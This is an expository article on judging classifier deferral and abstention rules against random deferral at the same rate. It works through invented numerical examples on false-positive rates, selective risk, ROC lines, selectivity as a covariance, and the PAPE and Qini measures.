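# Random deferral as a control for learned abstention rules

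## Deferral, alerts and the two ways false positives can fall

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as spam or not spam, a 4 or a 9, tumour or no tumour. Many classifiers work as alarms, checking a stream of cases and raising an alert, a positive decision that flags the case, when a case resembles what they are meant to detect. Engineers often add a second rule that defers, meaning it holds back some of the decisions that the classifier alone (the base system) would have made. It can do this by giving no answer, waiting, or passing the case to another decider. Matched random deferral is a baseline for judging such a rule that holds back decisions equally often but picks them at random.

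There are sound reasons to hold back a prediction or an alert. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model is too simple to follow the true boundary between them, from novelty, where a case resembles nothing in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. When an alarm runs over time, waiting may also bring better evidence. False alarms also annoy people. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) cites earlier research on tools that warn of hostile turns in online conversations, in which 62 per cent of users reported false positives as a common issue.

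When a team adds a rule that suppresses some alerts, the share of harmless cases that set off an alert can fall for two reasons. The system may be raising fewer alerts of every kind, or the suppressed alerts may be disproportionately false. Only the second involves recognising false alarms. Both tend to happen at once in practice, so a team may be right to conclude that its rule recognises false alarms, but it can't tell from the lower rate alone how much of the fall is due to that.

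### Four outcomes, and one number with two explanations

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A base system screens 1,000 cases. In 100 of them the thing it looks for is present (the truly positive cases) and in 900 it is absent (the truly negative ones). The system raises 260 alerts, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
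| Truly negative (900) | 180 false positives | 720 true negatives |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that receive an alert, here 180 of 900, or 20 per cent. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of truly positive cases that receive an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 260, or about 31 per cent. It is low even though the FPR looks moderate, because negative cases outnumber positive ones nine to one. The alert rate is the share of all cases that receive an alert, here 260 of 1,000, or 26 per cent.

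Suppose the team tries two deferral rules. The first withholds 45 alerts, all of them false. The second withholds one alert in four at random, 65 in all, which on average removes 45 false alerts and 20 true ones. Both leave 135 false positives among the 900 negative cases, so the FPR falls from 20 to 15 per cent. If the team publishes only that drop, readers can't tell whether the rule withheld only false alerts or chose alerts at random.

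A rule that only withholds alerts cannot raise the FPR, because it creates no false positives and the denominator stays fixed at 900 negative cases. A lower FPR is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the rule chooses well which alerts to withhold.

### What becomes of a deferred case

That argument assumed that a withheld alert counts as no alert. Deferral can also mean at least two other arrangements, and the arithmetic is different for each.

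A smoke alarm near a kitchen might wait a minute when the smoke looks like burnt toast. If the air clears, the alarm never sounds, and the evening is scored as a true negative if there was only toast or a false negative if there was a fire. If the smoke thickens, the alarm sounds a minute late, which still counts as an alert if it comes in time. Every case is therefore scored, even when the alarm waits. Kim and colleagues score their conversation forecaster this way, counting a conversation with no alert as one the system predicted would stay calm.

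A system abstains when it gives no answer and the case is left out of its score. For example, a plant-identification app may decline to name a blurred leaf, and the developer reports the error rate over only the photographs that the app did name. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the app receives 1,000 photographs, names 800 and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent.

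Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set another measure beside selective risk. Their generalized risk divides the same 40 errors by all 1,000 photographs, which gives 4 per cent. In terms of probability, selective risk is the chance of an error given that the system answered, while generalized risk is the chance that the system both answered and erred. The two are linked by a simple product:

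generalized risk = selective risk × coverage

The choice of denominator matters when judging whether a rule picks the right cases to abstain on. Any abstention, even a random one, lowers generalized risk or leaves it unchanged, as with the smoke alarm's FPR. Selective risk can rise or fall, and random abstention leaves it unchanged on average. Traub and colleagues propose generalized risk for averaging over all thresholds, where every method passes through the same range of coverages. At a single threshold, generalized risk means little unless coverage is reported with it.

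Selective risk is also easy to lower, though doing so takes at least some ability to rank cases. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a model can raise its accuracy just by answering only where it is most confident, which lowers its coverage. A model that almost never answers may be very accurate but useless.

In deferral, the system passes some cases to a second reader and uses that reader's answer. For example, a bank's cheque reader passes a smudged cheque to a clerk, and the clerk's reading goes into the account. The customer cares whether the bank booked the right figure, not who read it, so the score should cover every cheque and include the clerk's mistakes. The second reader could also be a larger, more expensive model. In either case, the score depends partly on how good the second reader is. A good one improves it even if cheques are deferred at random, and a poor one can make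 it worse.

The formal study of abstention began with machines that read cheques. In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation described a system for reading magnetic-ink characters on business documents, with a "rejection channel" for ambiguous input, and proposed judging such systems by their error rate at a given rejection rate. In Chow's later IBM paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a reject means that the system withholds its decision and the item is rescanned or inspected manually. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Chow showed that the best rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, 1 − *t*. If a correct reading has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1, then *t* is the loss from a rejection. A bank that considers manual inspection a tenth as bad as a wrong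 entry should therefore reject every character whose most likely reading has a probability below 90 per cent.

Chow also noted that rejection discards some answers that would have been right. As the rejection rate rises, each further rejection catches fewer errors, because the most doubtful cases are rejected first. Unless errors are perfectly recognisable, even the best possible rule rejects some correct answers. It differs from random rejection in how many errors it catches for each correct answer it loses.

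### Keep the rate, randomise the choice

The control therefore replaces the learned rule with a random draw that ignores the content of each case and defers at the same rate, measured as a share of the decisions the rule could have deferred. The base system and the scoring stay the same. The learned rule would have matched the random version's result just by deferring that often, so only its gain beyond that result comes from its choice of cases. Kim and colleagues built their baseline this way, "maintaining the same likelihood of deferral", and random deferral alone produced more than half of the fall in false positives.

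Why insist on the same rate? Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, supply the argument. Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost ρ, somewhere between 0 and 1. The total cost of a system is then

errors that remain + ρ × number of rejections

If two rules reject the same number of cases, the second term cancels, and the rule that leaves fewer errors is better for any ρ. Otherwise, which rule is better can depend on ρ, and nobody has agreed on its value. Suppose one rule rejects 50 cases and leaves 60 errors, while another rejects 100 and leaves 40. The second rule is better if ρ is below 0.4 and worse if it is above. Condessa and colleagues identify two other comparisons that do not depend on ρ, between rules that keep the same number of correct answers and between rules that leave the same number of errors, but a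 random baseline is easiest to set by its rejection rate.

They also offer a direct measure of how well a rule chooses cases to reject. Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to right answers among the rejected cases, divided by the same ratio in the whole data set. Random deferral scores about 1, because cases rejected at random have roughly the same mix of wrong and right answers as the whole data set. A rule scores higher if errors are more concentrated among the cases it rejects.

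In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) write a rule as a selection function *c*(*x*), the probability that the system answers case *x*. For random deferral, *c*(*x*) equals the coverage for every case. A team looking for the best rule might assign a fixed loss to each rejection, as in Chow's model, and minimise the total expected loss. It might instead maximise coverage with a ceiling on selective risk, or minimise selective risk with a floor under coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of strategy is optimal for all three aims. The system answers when the expected loss on the case is below a threshold, rejects when it is above, and decides at random, if at all, only for cases exactly at the threshold. Finding this optimum requires the true probabilities, which no team knows. A learned rule will usually perform somewhere between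 the optimum and random deferral, though it can do worse than random deferral.

The deferral rate is meaningful only if the team specifies which decisions are eligible for deferral. For a rule that suppresses alerts, these are the alerts that the base system would have raised. In the screening example, the random rule withheld 65 alerts, a quarter of all alerts but only 6.5 per cent of all cases. If it had instead deferred 6.5 per cent of all 1,000 cases at random, it would have withheld only about 17 alerts, and the other deferrals would have fallen on cases with no alert to withhold. That would be a much weaker control, and the learned rule would look better than it is.

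The other condition is that there is a base system to go back to. If the deferral rule is a separate filter, or a threshold on the classifier's confidence, an engineer can replace it with the random draw. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe integrated rejectors, single models that learn to output either a prediction or a rejection, in which the effects of the predictor and the rejector can't be separated. With such a model, the team has to choose a classifier to pair with the random draw, and a weak choice makes the learned rule look better than it is.

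## What random deferral does to each performance measure

The screening system from the earlier example raises 260 alerts over 1,000 cases, 80 of them true and 180 false. Suppose the team cancels 78 of these alerts (30 per cent) and counts each cancelled alert as no alert. Cancelling at random would remove, on average, 24 true alerts and 54 false ones, which is 30 per cent of each. Suppose a learned rule also cancels 78 alerts, of which 12 are true and 66 false.

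| | Base system | Random cancellation (average) | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 56 | 68 |
| False alerts | 180 | 126 | 114 |
| Recall | 80% | 56% | 68% |
| FPR | 20% | 14% | 12.7% |
| Precision | 30.8% | 30.8% | 37.4% |

If the team compared the learned rule only with the base system, it would report that the FPR fell by 7.3 percentage points. Cancelling the same number of alerts at random lowers the FPR by 6.0 points, to 14 per cent, so only 1.3 points come from the choice of which alerts to cancel.

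The learned rule's FPR is only 1.3 points lower than random deferral's, but the rule also keeps 12 true alerts that the random draw would have cancelled, so recall is 68 per cent instead of 56. Both versions cancel 78 alerts, so for every extra false alert that the learned rule cancels, it cancels one fewer true alert. The two gains differ as percentages because 12 alerts are 1.3 per cent of the 900 negative cases but 12 per cent of the 100 positive ones. When positive cases are rare, good selection therefore improves recall more than the FPR, and a team that reports only the FPR omits most of the improvement.

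### The line to the origin

The same arithmetic works for any alarm. If a random draw cancels each alert with probability *d*, true and false alerts both survive with probability 1 − *d*. On average, therefore:

recall after cancellation = (1 − *d*) × base recall

FPR after cancellation = (1 − *d*) × base FPR

Both rates shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the example, recall is four times the FPR both before and after the random cancellation.

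A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot shows this, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. Each system is a single point, and better systems are nearer the top left corner. The base system has an FPR of 20 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent. As *d* grows from 0 to 1, random cancellation moves its point down a straight line to the origin, which represents a system that never raises an alert. At *d* = 0.3, the FPR is 14 per cent and recall is 56 per cent. The learned rule, with an FPR of 12.7 per cent and a recall of 68 per cent, is well above the line.

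Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, prove more generally that a system that flips a weighted coin to choose between two classifiers for each case can reach any point on the straight line between them. Random cancellation is the special case in which one classifier never raises an alert. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who study weather forecasts, show in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* why the line is straight. If cases are randomly divided between two alert thresholds, each of the four outcome counts is on average a weighted mix of the counts at those thresholds. The numbers of positive and negative cases do not change, so recall and the FPR mix in the same proportions.

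The coin-flip result also covers deferral to a second reader. Suppose a clinician with a recall of 90 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent takes over a random 30 per cent of the 1,000 cases. The combined system moves towards the clinician's point instead of the origin, with an expected recall of 83 per cent and an expected FPR of 17 per cent. Both figures improve even though the deferred cases are picked at random.

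For a rule that only cancels alerts, the line to the origin is also a line of constant precision. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, a paper on alarms for hospital patients, derive its slope. If *p* is the share of cases that are positive, all systems with precision α lie on a line through the origin with slope

[α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

In the example this is 4/9 × 9, or 4. A rule that cancels alerts lands above the line exactly when it raises precision, which happens exactly when false alerts are more common among the alerts it cancels than among all alerts. The learned rule meets this condition, since 85 per cent of the alerts it cancels are false, compared with 69 per cent of all alerts. A rule on the line does no better than cancelling alerts at random, and a rule below it does worse, so a rule is selective only if it lands above the line.

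Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey in which critical care physicians in South Korea named excessive false positives as their top concern about early warning systems. The median respondent wanted a precision of at least 28.5 per cent. If an alarm has a precision of 25 per cent, random cancellation will not raise it to that level, however many alarms are cancelled. Nurses would hear fewer alarms, but three in four would still be false.

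Ratigan and colleagues also draw a line for staff capacity, the number of alerts that staff can handle. Systems that raise the same number of alerts lie on a line whose slope is minus the number of negative cases divided by the number of positive ones, here −9. The learned rule and its random version both raise 182 alerts, so they lie on the same line. The learned rule is 1.33 points to the left of the random version and 12 points above it because it replaces 12 false alerts with 12 true ones.

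Provost and Fawcett compute a system's expected cost by adding up the costs of its misses and its false alarms. This sum changes at a constant rate along any straight line in the plot, including the one that random cancellation follows. So if cancelling some alerts at random lowers the expected cost, cancelling all of them lowers it more. In the example, random cancellation loses 80 true alerts for every 180 false ones it removes, which lowers the expected cost only if a miss costs less than 2.25 false alarms. A team with such costs should switch the alarm off. The learned rule loses 12 true alerts and removes 66 false ones, so it lowers the expected cost as long as a miss costs less than 5.5 false alarms. If a miss costs as much as four false alarms, the learned rule lowers the expected cost and random cancellation raises it, though both lower the FPR.

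### Which measures improve by chance

Whether a measure improves under random deferral depends mostly on its denominator. In the table, the deferral rate *d* is the share of the eligible decisions in the second column that are deferred.

| Measure | Eligible decisions | Average effect of random deferral |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | Alerts | Falls by the fraction *d* |
| Recall | Alerts | Falls by the fraction *d* |
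| Precision | Alerts | None |
| Overall accuracy | Alerts | Rises if most alerts are false, falls if most are true |
| Hallucination rate over all questions | Answers | Falls by the fraction *d* |
| Number of accepted errors | Answers | Falls by the fraction *d* |
| Selective risk | Answers | None |

The hallucination rate is the share of all questions to which a language model gives a wrong answer. It is the same measure as the generalized risk of Traub and colleagues. Like the FPR, it has a fixed denominator, so random deferral lowers it on average. Precision and selective risk do not change on average, because their denominators shrink along with the errors. A single draw will differ slightly from the average. In the example, the number of true alerts that a random draw cancels will usually be within three or four of the average of 24.

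Precision stays put however rare the positive cases are. Pic and colleagues write it in terms of the share of positive cases, *p*:

precision = (*p* × recall) ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Random cancellation multiplies both recall and the FPR by 1 − *d*, so the ratio between them stays the same. *When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding malware in snapshots of computer memory. The system flags 44 per cent of the snapshots labelled infected and 31 per cent of those labelled clean, a ratio of 1.41. If one computer in a hundred were infected, only 1.4 per cent of its alerts would be right, and cancelling alerts at random would not change that proportion. Chudasama and colleagues calculate that, at this infection rate, the ratio would have to reach 99 before an alert was as likely to be right as wrong.

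Overall accuracy can move in either direction. A cancelled false alert turns an error into a correct decision, and a cancelled true alert does the reverse, so the average change is

*d* × (false alerts − true alerts) ÷ number of cases

In the example, 180 alerts are false and 80 are true, and randomly cancelling 30 per cent of them raises accuracy from 80 to 83 per cent. Now suppose that only the mix of cases changes, to 500 positive and 500 negative. With the same recall of 80 per cent and FPR of 20 per cent, the system raises 400 true alerts and 100 false ones, and randomly cancelling 30 per cent of them lowers accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent.

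When positives are rare, accuracy can be higher without an alarm than with one. In the original example, the learned rule brings accuracy to 85.4 per cent, but switching the alarm off brings it to 90 per cent, because 900 of the 1,000 cases are negative. Provost and Fawcett give a more extreme case, in which negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1 and a system that never raises an alert is 99.9 per cent accurate. So if most alerts are false, a rise in accuracy is no better evidence of selection than a fall in the FPR.

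### A risk reduction of 60 per cent

Counts of errors have the same weakness. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, describe a classifier that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. A second layer, with fixed rules, sends doubtful predictions to a human reviewer. It defers a prediction if the classifier's confidence is below 0.60, if the symptoms in the note do not support the category, or if the text has problems such as an unexpected mix of scripts. Ali and colleagues measure its benefit as a "risk reduction":

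risk reduction = (*U*<sub>all</sub> − *U*) ÷ *U*<sub>all</sub>

Here *U*<sub>all</sub> is the number of errors if the system accepts every prediction, and *U* is the number of errors among the predictions it accepts with the layer in place. On average, random deferral leaves a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so its risk reduction is *d*. A system could reach a risk reduction of 90 per cent by sending nine in ten notes to the reviewer at random.

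In a test on 5,000 notes, the layer deferred 27.7 per cent of the predictions and cut the accepted errors from about 1,425 to about 564, a risk reduction of 60.4 per cent. Random deferral at the same rate would have reduced risk by 27.7 per cent on average, diverting about 395 errors instead of 861. Nearly half of the layer's risk reduction therefore comes from the number of predictions deferred. Selecting which predictions to defer adds a substantial 32.7 percentage points.

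Ali and colleagues include no random baseline, but they report coverage (72.3 per cent) beside the risk reduction, so a reader can do this subtraction. Accuracy was 84.4 per cent among the accepted predictions, against 71.5 per cent when the system accepted everything. Random deferral would have left it at 71.5 per cent on average, so the whole rise of 12.9 points reflects selection. They state that the layer diverts errors and does not correct them. In their hypothetical scenario, reviewers correct 70 per cent of the diverted errors, or about 603. Under the same assumption, reviewers would correct about 276 errors if the same number of notes were deferred at random.

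### What an abstention is worth

An abstention is neither right nor wrong, but researchers have to assign it some value when they give a model a single score over all questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that researchers usually make this choice without stating it. Ranking models by overall accuracy treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer, since neither adds to the number of correct answers. Ranking them by hallucination rate treats it the same as a correct answer, since neither adds to the number of wrong ones. Some researchers subtract the hallucination rate from accuracy, which puts an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a wrong one.

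A short calculation shows when random abstention pays. Give a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *v* for an abstention. Let *a* be its accuracy when it answers every question. If it then withholds a share *d* of its answers at random, its average score becomes

(1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *v*

Random abstention raises the score whenever *v* is greater than *a*. Ranking by hallucination rate sets *v* at 1, so random abstention helps every model that makes any errors. Ranking by accuracy sets *v* at 0, so random abstention hurts every model that gets anything right. Ranking by accuracy minus hallucination rate sets *v* at one half, so random abstention helps any model that answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. For example, a model that is right on 40 per cent of questions and wrong on 60 per cent scores −20, and abstaining on a random half of the questions would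 raise its score to about −10. Zhang and colleagues write that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision".

In Chow's terms, *v* is the rejection threshold 1 − *t*, where *t* is the loss from a rejection. A researcher who ranks models by hallucination rate has therefore in effect set *t* to zero.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. One answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while the other answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right.

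| | Model that answers 5% | Model that answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate over all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 4.9 points | 64 points |

The 5 per cent model has the lower hallucination rate, but the 80 per cent model does better on the other two scores. On the points scale above, the 5 per cent model scores higher only if an abstention is worth more than about 0.89 of a correct answer. None of these scores measures which model is better at recognising its own mistakes. The 80 per cent model might also be right 99 per cent of the time if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions on which it was most confident.

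Random abstention gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in hallucination rates could come from answering fewer questions. If the model that answers 80 per cent of questions withheld 15 of every 16 answers at random, it would answer 5 per cent, like the other model, and its hallucination rate would fall from 8 to 0.5 per cent. That drop accounts for 7.5 of the 7.95 points between the two models. The remaining 0.45 points might reflect better selection of which questions to answer, or a model that would make fewer errors even if it answered every question.

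Researchers can avoid putting a value on abstentions by scoring only the questions that a model answers, but the score then hides how many it left unanswered. In the malware study, one version of the system reached a verdict on 41 of 43 snapshots and agreed with the labels on 22 of them. Chudasama and colleagues report an accuracy of 53.7 per cent on the decided cases, and of 51.2 per cent if the two abstentions count as errors. Counting them as correct would give 55.8 per cent. The figures are close because this version rarely abstained. Another version sent 42 of the 43 snapshots to a human analyst, labelled the last one an unknown anomaly, and never gave a verdict of malicious or benign. It produced no false alarms, so it would come top of any ranking by false-positive rate. Chudasama and colleagues report the deferral rate as a burden, since every deferred snapshot takes up an examiner's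 time.

Zhang and colleagues keep coverage and selective risk separate, and compare two methods' selective risk only where their coverage is the same.

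## Selectivity defined as the gain over random deferral

Accuracy, recall and the hallucination rate each score a deferral differently, but one formula gives the gain over random deferral for any measure that sums a score over cases. The formula uses two numbers for each eligible case. *D* is 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 otherwise. δ is the benefit of deferring the case, calculated as the outcome with deferral minus the outcome without it. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, δ is +1 when deferral turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it does the reverse, and 0 when it makes no difference.

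Write E[ ] for the average over all eligible cases. E[*D*] is then the deferral rate, and E[δ] is what the team would gain per case by deferring everything. A learned rule collects δ only on the cases it defers, so its gain over the base system is E[*D*δ]. A random draw at the same rate has the same chance of deferring every case, so its average gain is E[*D*] × E[δ]. The difference between the two gains is the rule's selectivity:

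selectivity = E[*D*δ] − E[*D*] × E[δ]

This quantity is the covariance of *D* and δ. It is positive if the rule tends to defer cases with an above-average benefit, zero if its choices are unrelated to the benefit, and negative if it tends to defer cases with a below-average benefit.

Suppose a bank's cheque reader ranks ten cheques from most to least doubtful and passes the top four to a clerk. To test the rule, the bank has the clerk read all ten.

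| Cheque | Machine | Clerk | δ | *D* | *D*δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | right | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | right | right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | right | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | wrong | right | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | right | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | right | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | right | wrong | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | right | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
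| Average | | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The machine alone reads six cheques correctly, and with the rule the bank gets eight right, a gain of 0.2 per cheque. Passing four random cheques to the clerk would gain 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 on average. The rule's selectivity is therefore 0.12, or 1.2 extra correct cheques in ten. The best possible choice of four would include cheques 1, 3 and 6 and have a selectivity of 0.22, so the rule achieves a little over half of the maximum selectivity.

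Selectivity differs from the rejection quality of Condessa and colleagues, which measures how often the machine is wrong on the cases it rejects. The machine misread cheque 2, for example, so rejecting it raises rejection quality. But the clerk misread it too, so deferring it didn't help the bank, and δ is 0.

The same quantity can be written as

selectivity = E[*D*] × (average δ among deferred cases − average δ among all eligible cases)

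For the cheques, this is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2), again 0.12.

When a rule only cancels alerts, δ takes two values. If cancelling a false alert gains *a* and cancelling a true one loses *b*, selectivity is (*a* + *b*) times the covariance between *D* and an indicator that is 1 for false alerts and 0 for true ones. People who disagree about how harmful a miss is will therefore disagree about the size of a rule's selectivity, but not about whether it is positive. They may well disagree about whether the rule is worth having. The learned rule in the screening example is selective however harmful a miss is, but it does more harm than good if misses are harmful enough.

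### The same quantity in medicine and public policy

Doctors and governments often use rules to choose whom to treat. If a treatment helps most people, a rule that treats many of them will produce good results whomever it picks. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, therefore compare a treatment rule with one that randomly treats the same proportion of people. They call the difference the population average prescriptive effect (PAPE). Let *f* be 1 if the rule treats a person and 0 if not, and let *p* be the share of people it treats. *Y*(1) is a person's outcome with treatment, *Y*(0) the outcome without it, and *Y*(*f*) the outcome under the rule. Then

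PAPE = E[*Y*(*f*) − *p* × *Y*(1) − (1 − *p*) × *Y*(0)]

A few steps turn this into the covariance. Under the rule, each person's outcome is *Y*(0), plus the treatment effect *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) if the rule treats that person. The average outcome under the rule is therefore E[*Y*(0)] + E[*f* × effect]. Under random treatment it is E[*Y*(0)] + *p* × E[effect]. Subtracting one from the other removes E[*Y*(0)] and leaves

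PAPE = E[*f* × effect] − *p* × E[effect]

If the treatment is deferral, *f* is *D*, the effect is δ, and the PAPE is selectivity. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, state the result as a covariance.

Li and Imai also derive an upper limit on the PAPE. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the PAPE is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)) times the standard deviation of the effect, where *p* is the proportion of people treated. The square root is 0.5 for a rule that treats half of the people and about 0.22 for one that treats 5 per cent. A rule that treats very few people, or nearly everyone, can therefore differ less from a random draw. Li and Imai advise against ranking rules by their PAPE when they treat very different proportions, and recommend comparing average outcomes under the same limit on how many people each rule may treat.

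Selectivity also depends on how much there is to gain from choosing. *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination* (Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues, 2026) reports the PAPE of a perfectly informed rule, which treats exactly those patients whose expected effect is positive, in 20 simulated populations. Outcomes were either good or bad, so the PAPE could not exceed 0.5. It reached 0.48 in a population where treatment greatly helped or greatly harmed most patients, but only 0.005 in one where most effects were close to zero. A low PAPE can therefore mean that the rule selects patients poorly or that the selection hardly matters. On another measure, the concentration of benefit, the second population had a perfect score of 1, as happens whenever the average effect is zero. The PAPE keeps the units of the outcome, so a reader can see that the perfect rule would improve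 the results of only five patients in a thousand.

### From one deferral rate to all of them

Many rules score each case, and the team decides how far down the ranking to defer, so selectivity has a different value at each deferral rate. Imai and Li plot the average outcome against the budget, the largest share of people that the rule may treat. Under random treatment, the plot is a straight line from the average outcome when nobody is treated to the average when everybody is. The rule's PAPE at a given budget is the height of its curve above this line. The area between the curve and the line, which Imai and Li call the area under the prescriptive effect curve (AUPEC), is the average PAPE over all budgets.

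A rule may not have to use its whole budget. If it treats only people whose predicted benefit is positive, its curve is flat after the last of them. If it must use the whole budget, the AUPEC is the same as the Qini coefficient, apart from a factor for the number of people. Marketers use this coefficient to judge models that rank customers by how much an advertisement would change their behaviour. A customer who would have bought the product anyway is a poor target, just as a cheque that the machine reads correctly is a poor one to defer.

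The Qini coefficient for the ten cheques can be calculated from the rule's gain over random deferral at each number of cheques deferred. Deferring only cheque 1 gains one correct reading, compared with an average of 0.2 for a random cheque, a difference of 0.8. As the number of deferred cheques rises from one to ten, the differences are 0.8, 0.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 0.2 and 0. The last difference is zero because the rule and random deferral both defer all ten cheques. The differences average 1.0 correct reading per ten cheques, so the rule's average selectivity is 0.1.

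In *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) place the Qini coefficient in a wider family of measures. Each starts with the average treatment effect among the top-ranked share *u* of people, minus the average effect among everyone. Multiplying that difference by *u* gives the PAPE at budget *u*, and averaging the product over all values of *u* gives the Qini coefficient. Their general formula implies that the coefficient is also the covariance between the benefit of treating a person and that person's place in the ranking, scaled from 0 for the lowest priority to 1 for the highest.

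AUTOC, another member of the family, averages the difference without multiplying it by *u*. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating treatment-effect models, notes that AUTOC puts more emphasis on the highest-ranked people. That emphasis suits a bank whose clerk has time for only a few cheques. Any average over budgets can hide a change of sign, since a rule may do better than random deferral at low deferral rates and worse at high ones.

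### Picking well and being worth using

Imai and Li illustrate the PAPE with two rules, one that treats 20 per cent of people and one that treats 80 per cent. The broader rule has the higher average outcome, but it does worse than treating 80 per cent of people at random. The narrower rule does better than treating 20 per cent at random. The numbers below are invented to fit their description.

| | Average outcome | Random treatment at the same rate | PAPE |
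|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Narrow rule (20%) | 54 | 52 | +2 |
| Broad rule (80%) | 57 | 58 | −1 |
| Treat everybody | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If treatment is free and the hospital has to use one of the two rules, a manager who cares about patients' outcomes is right to choose the broad one, since 57 is better than 54. But the better outcome doesn't show that the rule selects patients well. The broad rule's gain of 7 points consists of 8 points from treating so many people and a loss of 1 point from its choice of people. A manager who knows only the average outcome might conclude that the model is good at finding patients who need treatment, and pay to use it elsewhere. With the PAPE as well, the manager would see that the hospital could get 58 by treating the same number of patients chosen at random, and 60 by treating everybody.

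The answer to the deployment question changes once treatment has a cost. Let each deferral, or each treatment, cost *c* in the units of the outcome. The net gain over the base system is then

net gain = E[*D*] × (E[δ] − *c*) + selectivity

The first term is the net gain from random deferral at the same rate, and the second is what the rule's choices add. A fixed penalty per deferral cancels out of selectivity, as it did in Condessa and colleagues' comparison. In the table, the average benefit of treatment is 10 points. If the penalty for treating a person is also 10 points, the first term is zero at every rate and the net gain equals the PAPE. The narrow rule then does 2 points better than treating nobody, and the broad rule does 1 point worse. When the penalty is small, the first term is the larger one, and even a poor rule can be worth using.

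Imai and Li report a similar pattern for class sizes. A Tennessee experiment randomly assigned children starting kindergarten to small or regular classes. Imai and Li took data on 1,911 of these children, trained three machine-learning methods on 70 per cent of them to predict who would gain from a small class, and tested the resulting rules on the rest. With no limit on places, the rules put between 78 and 100 per cent of pupils in small classes, and none clearly beat giving out the same number of places at random. One rule gave every pupil a place, so its PAPE was exactly zero.

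When only 20 per cent of pupils could get a place in a small class, rules from the causal forest method beat random assignment by 2.6 points in maths and 3.0 in writing (standard errors 1.3 and 1.2). In the full data, a small class raised maths scores by 5.8 points on average, so giving places to a random fifth of pupils would raise the overall average by only about 1.2 points. Imai and Li explain that two of the methods, including causal forest, could identify pupils who benefited a great deal, but also gave places to pupils who had a small predicted benefit and did not benefit. The evidence against the broad rules is not entirely consistent, because when Imai and Li cross-validated on all the pupils, causal forest gave places to 79 per cent of them and still beat random assignment in maths by 2.3 points (standard error 0.8).

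### When deferral does harm on average

Imai and Li define the PAPE on the assumption that treatment helps on average. If treatment does harm on average, random treatment makes outcomes worse whatever share of people is treated, so the best random policy is to treat nobody. They note that the average outcome is then enough to evaluate a rule.

The same applies to deferral, where a rule can beat the matched random baseline and still reduce accuracy. Suppose the clerk is worse than the machine, so that deferring a cheque loses 0.3 correct readings on average. A rule defers 40 per cent of the cheques, choosing ones on which the average loss is only 0.1. Averaged over all cheques, the rule loses 0.04 correct readings per cheque and random deferral loses 0.12, so the rule has a selectivity of +0.08. The bank would still get more correct readings by never deferring, so a team should also compare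 its rule with that baseline.

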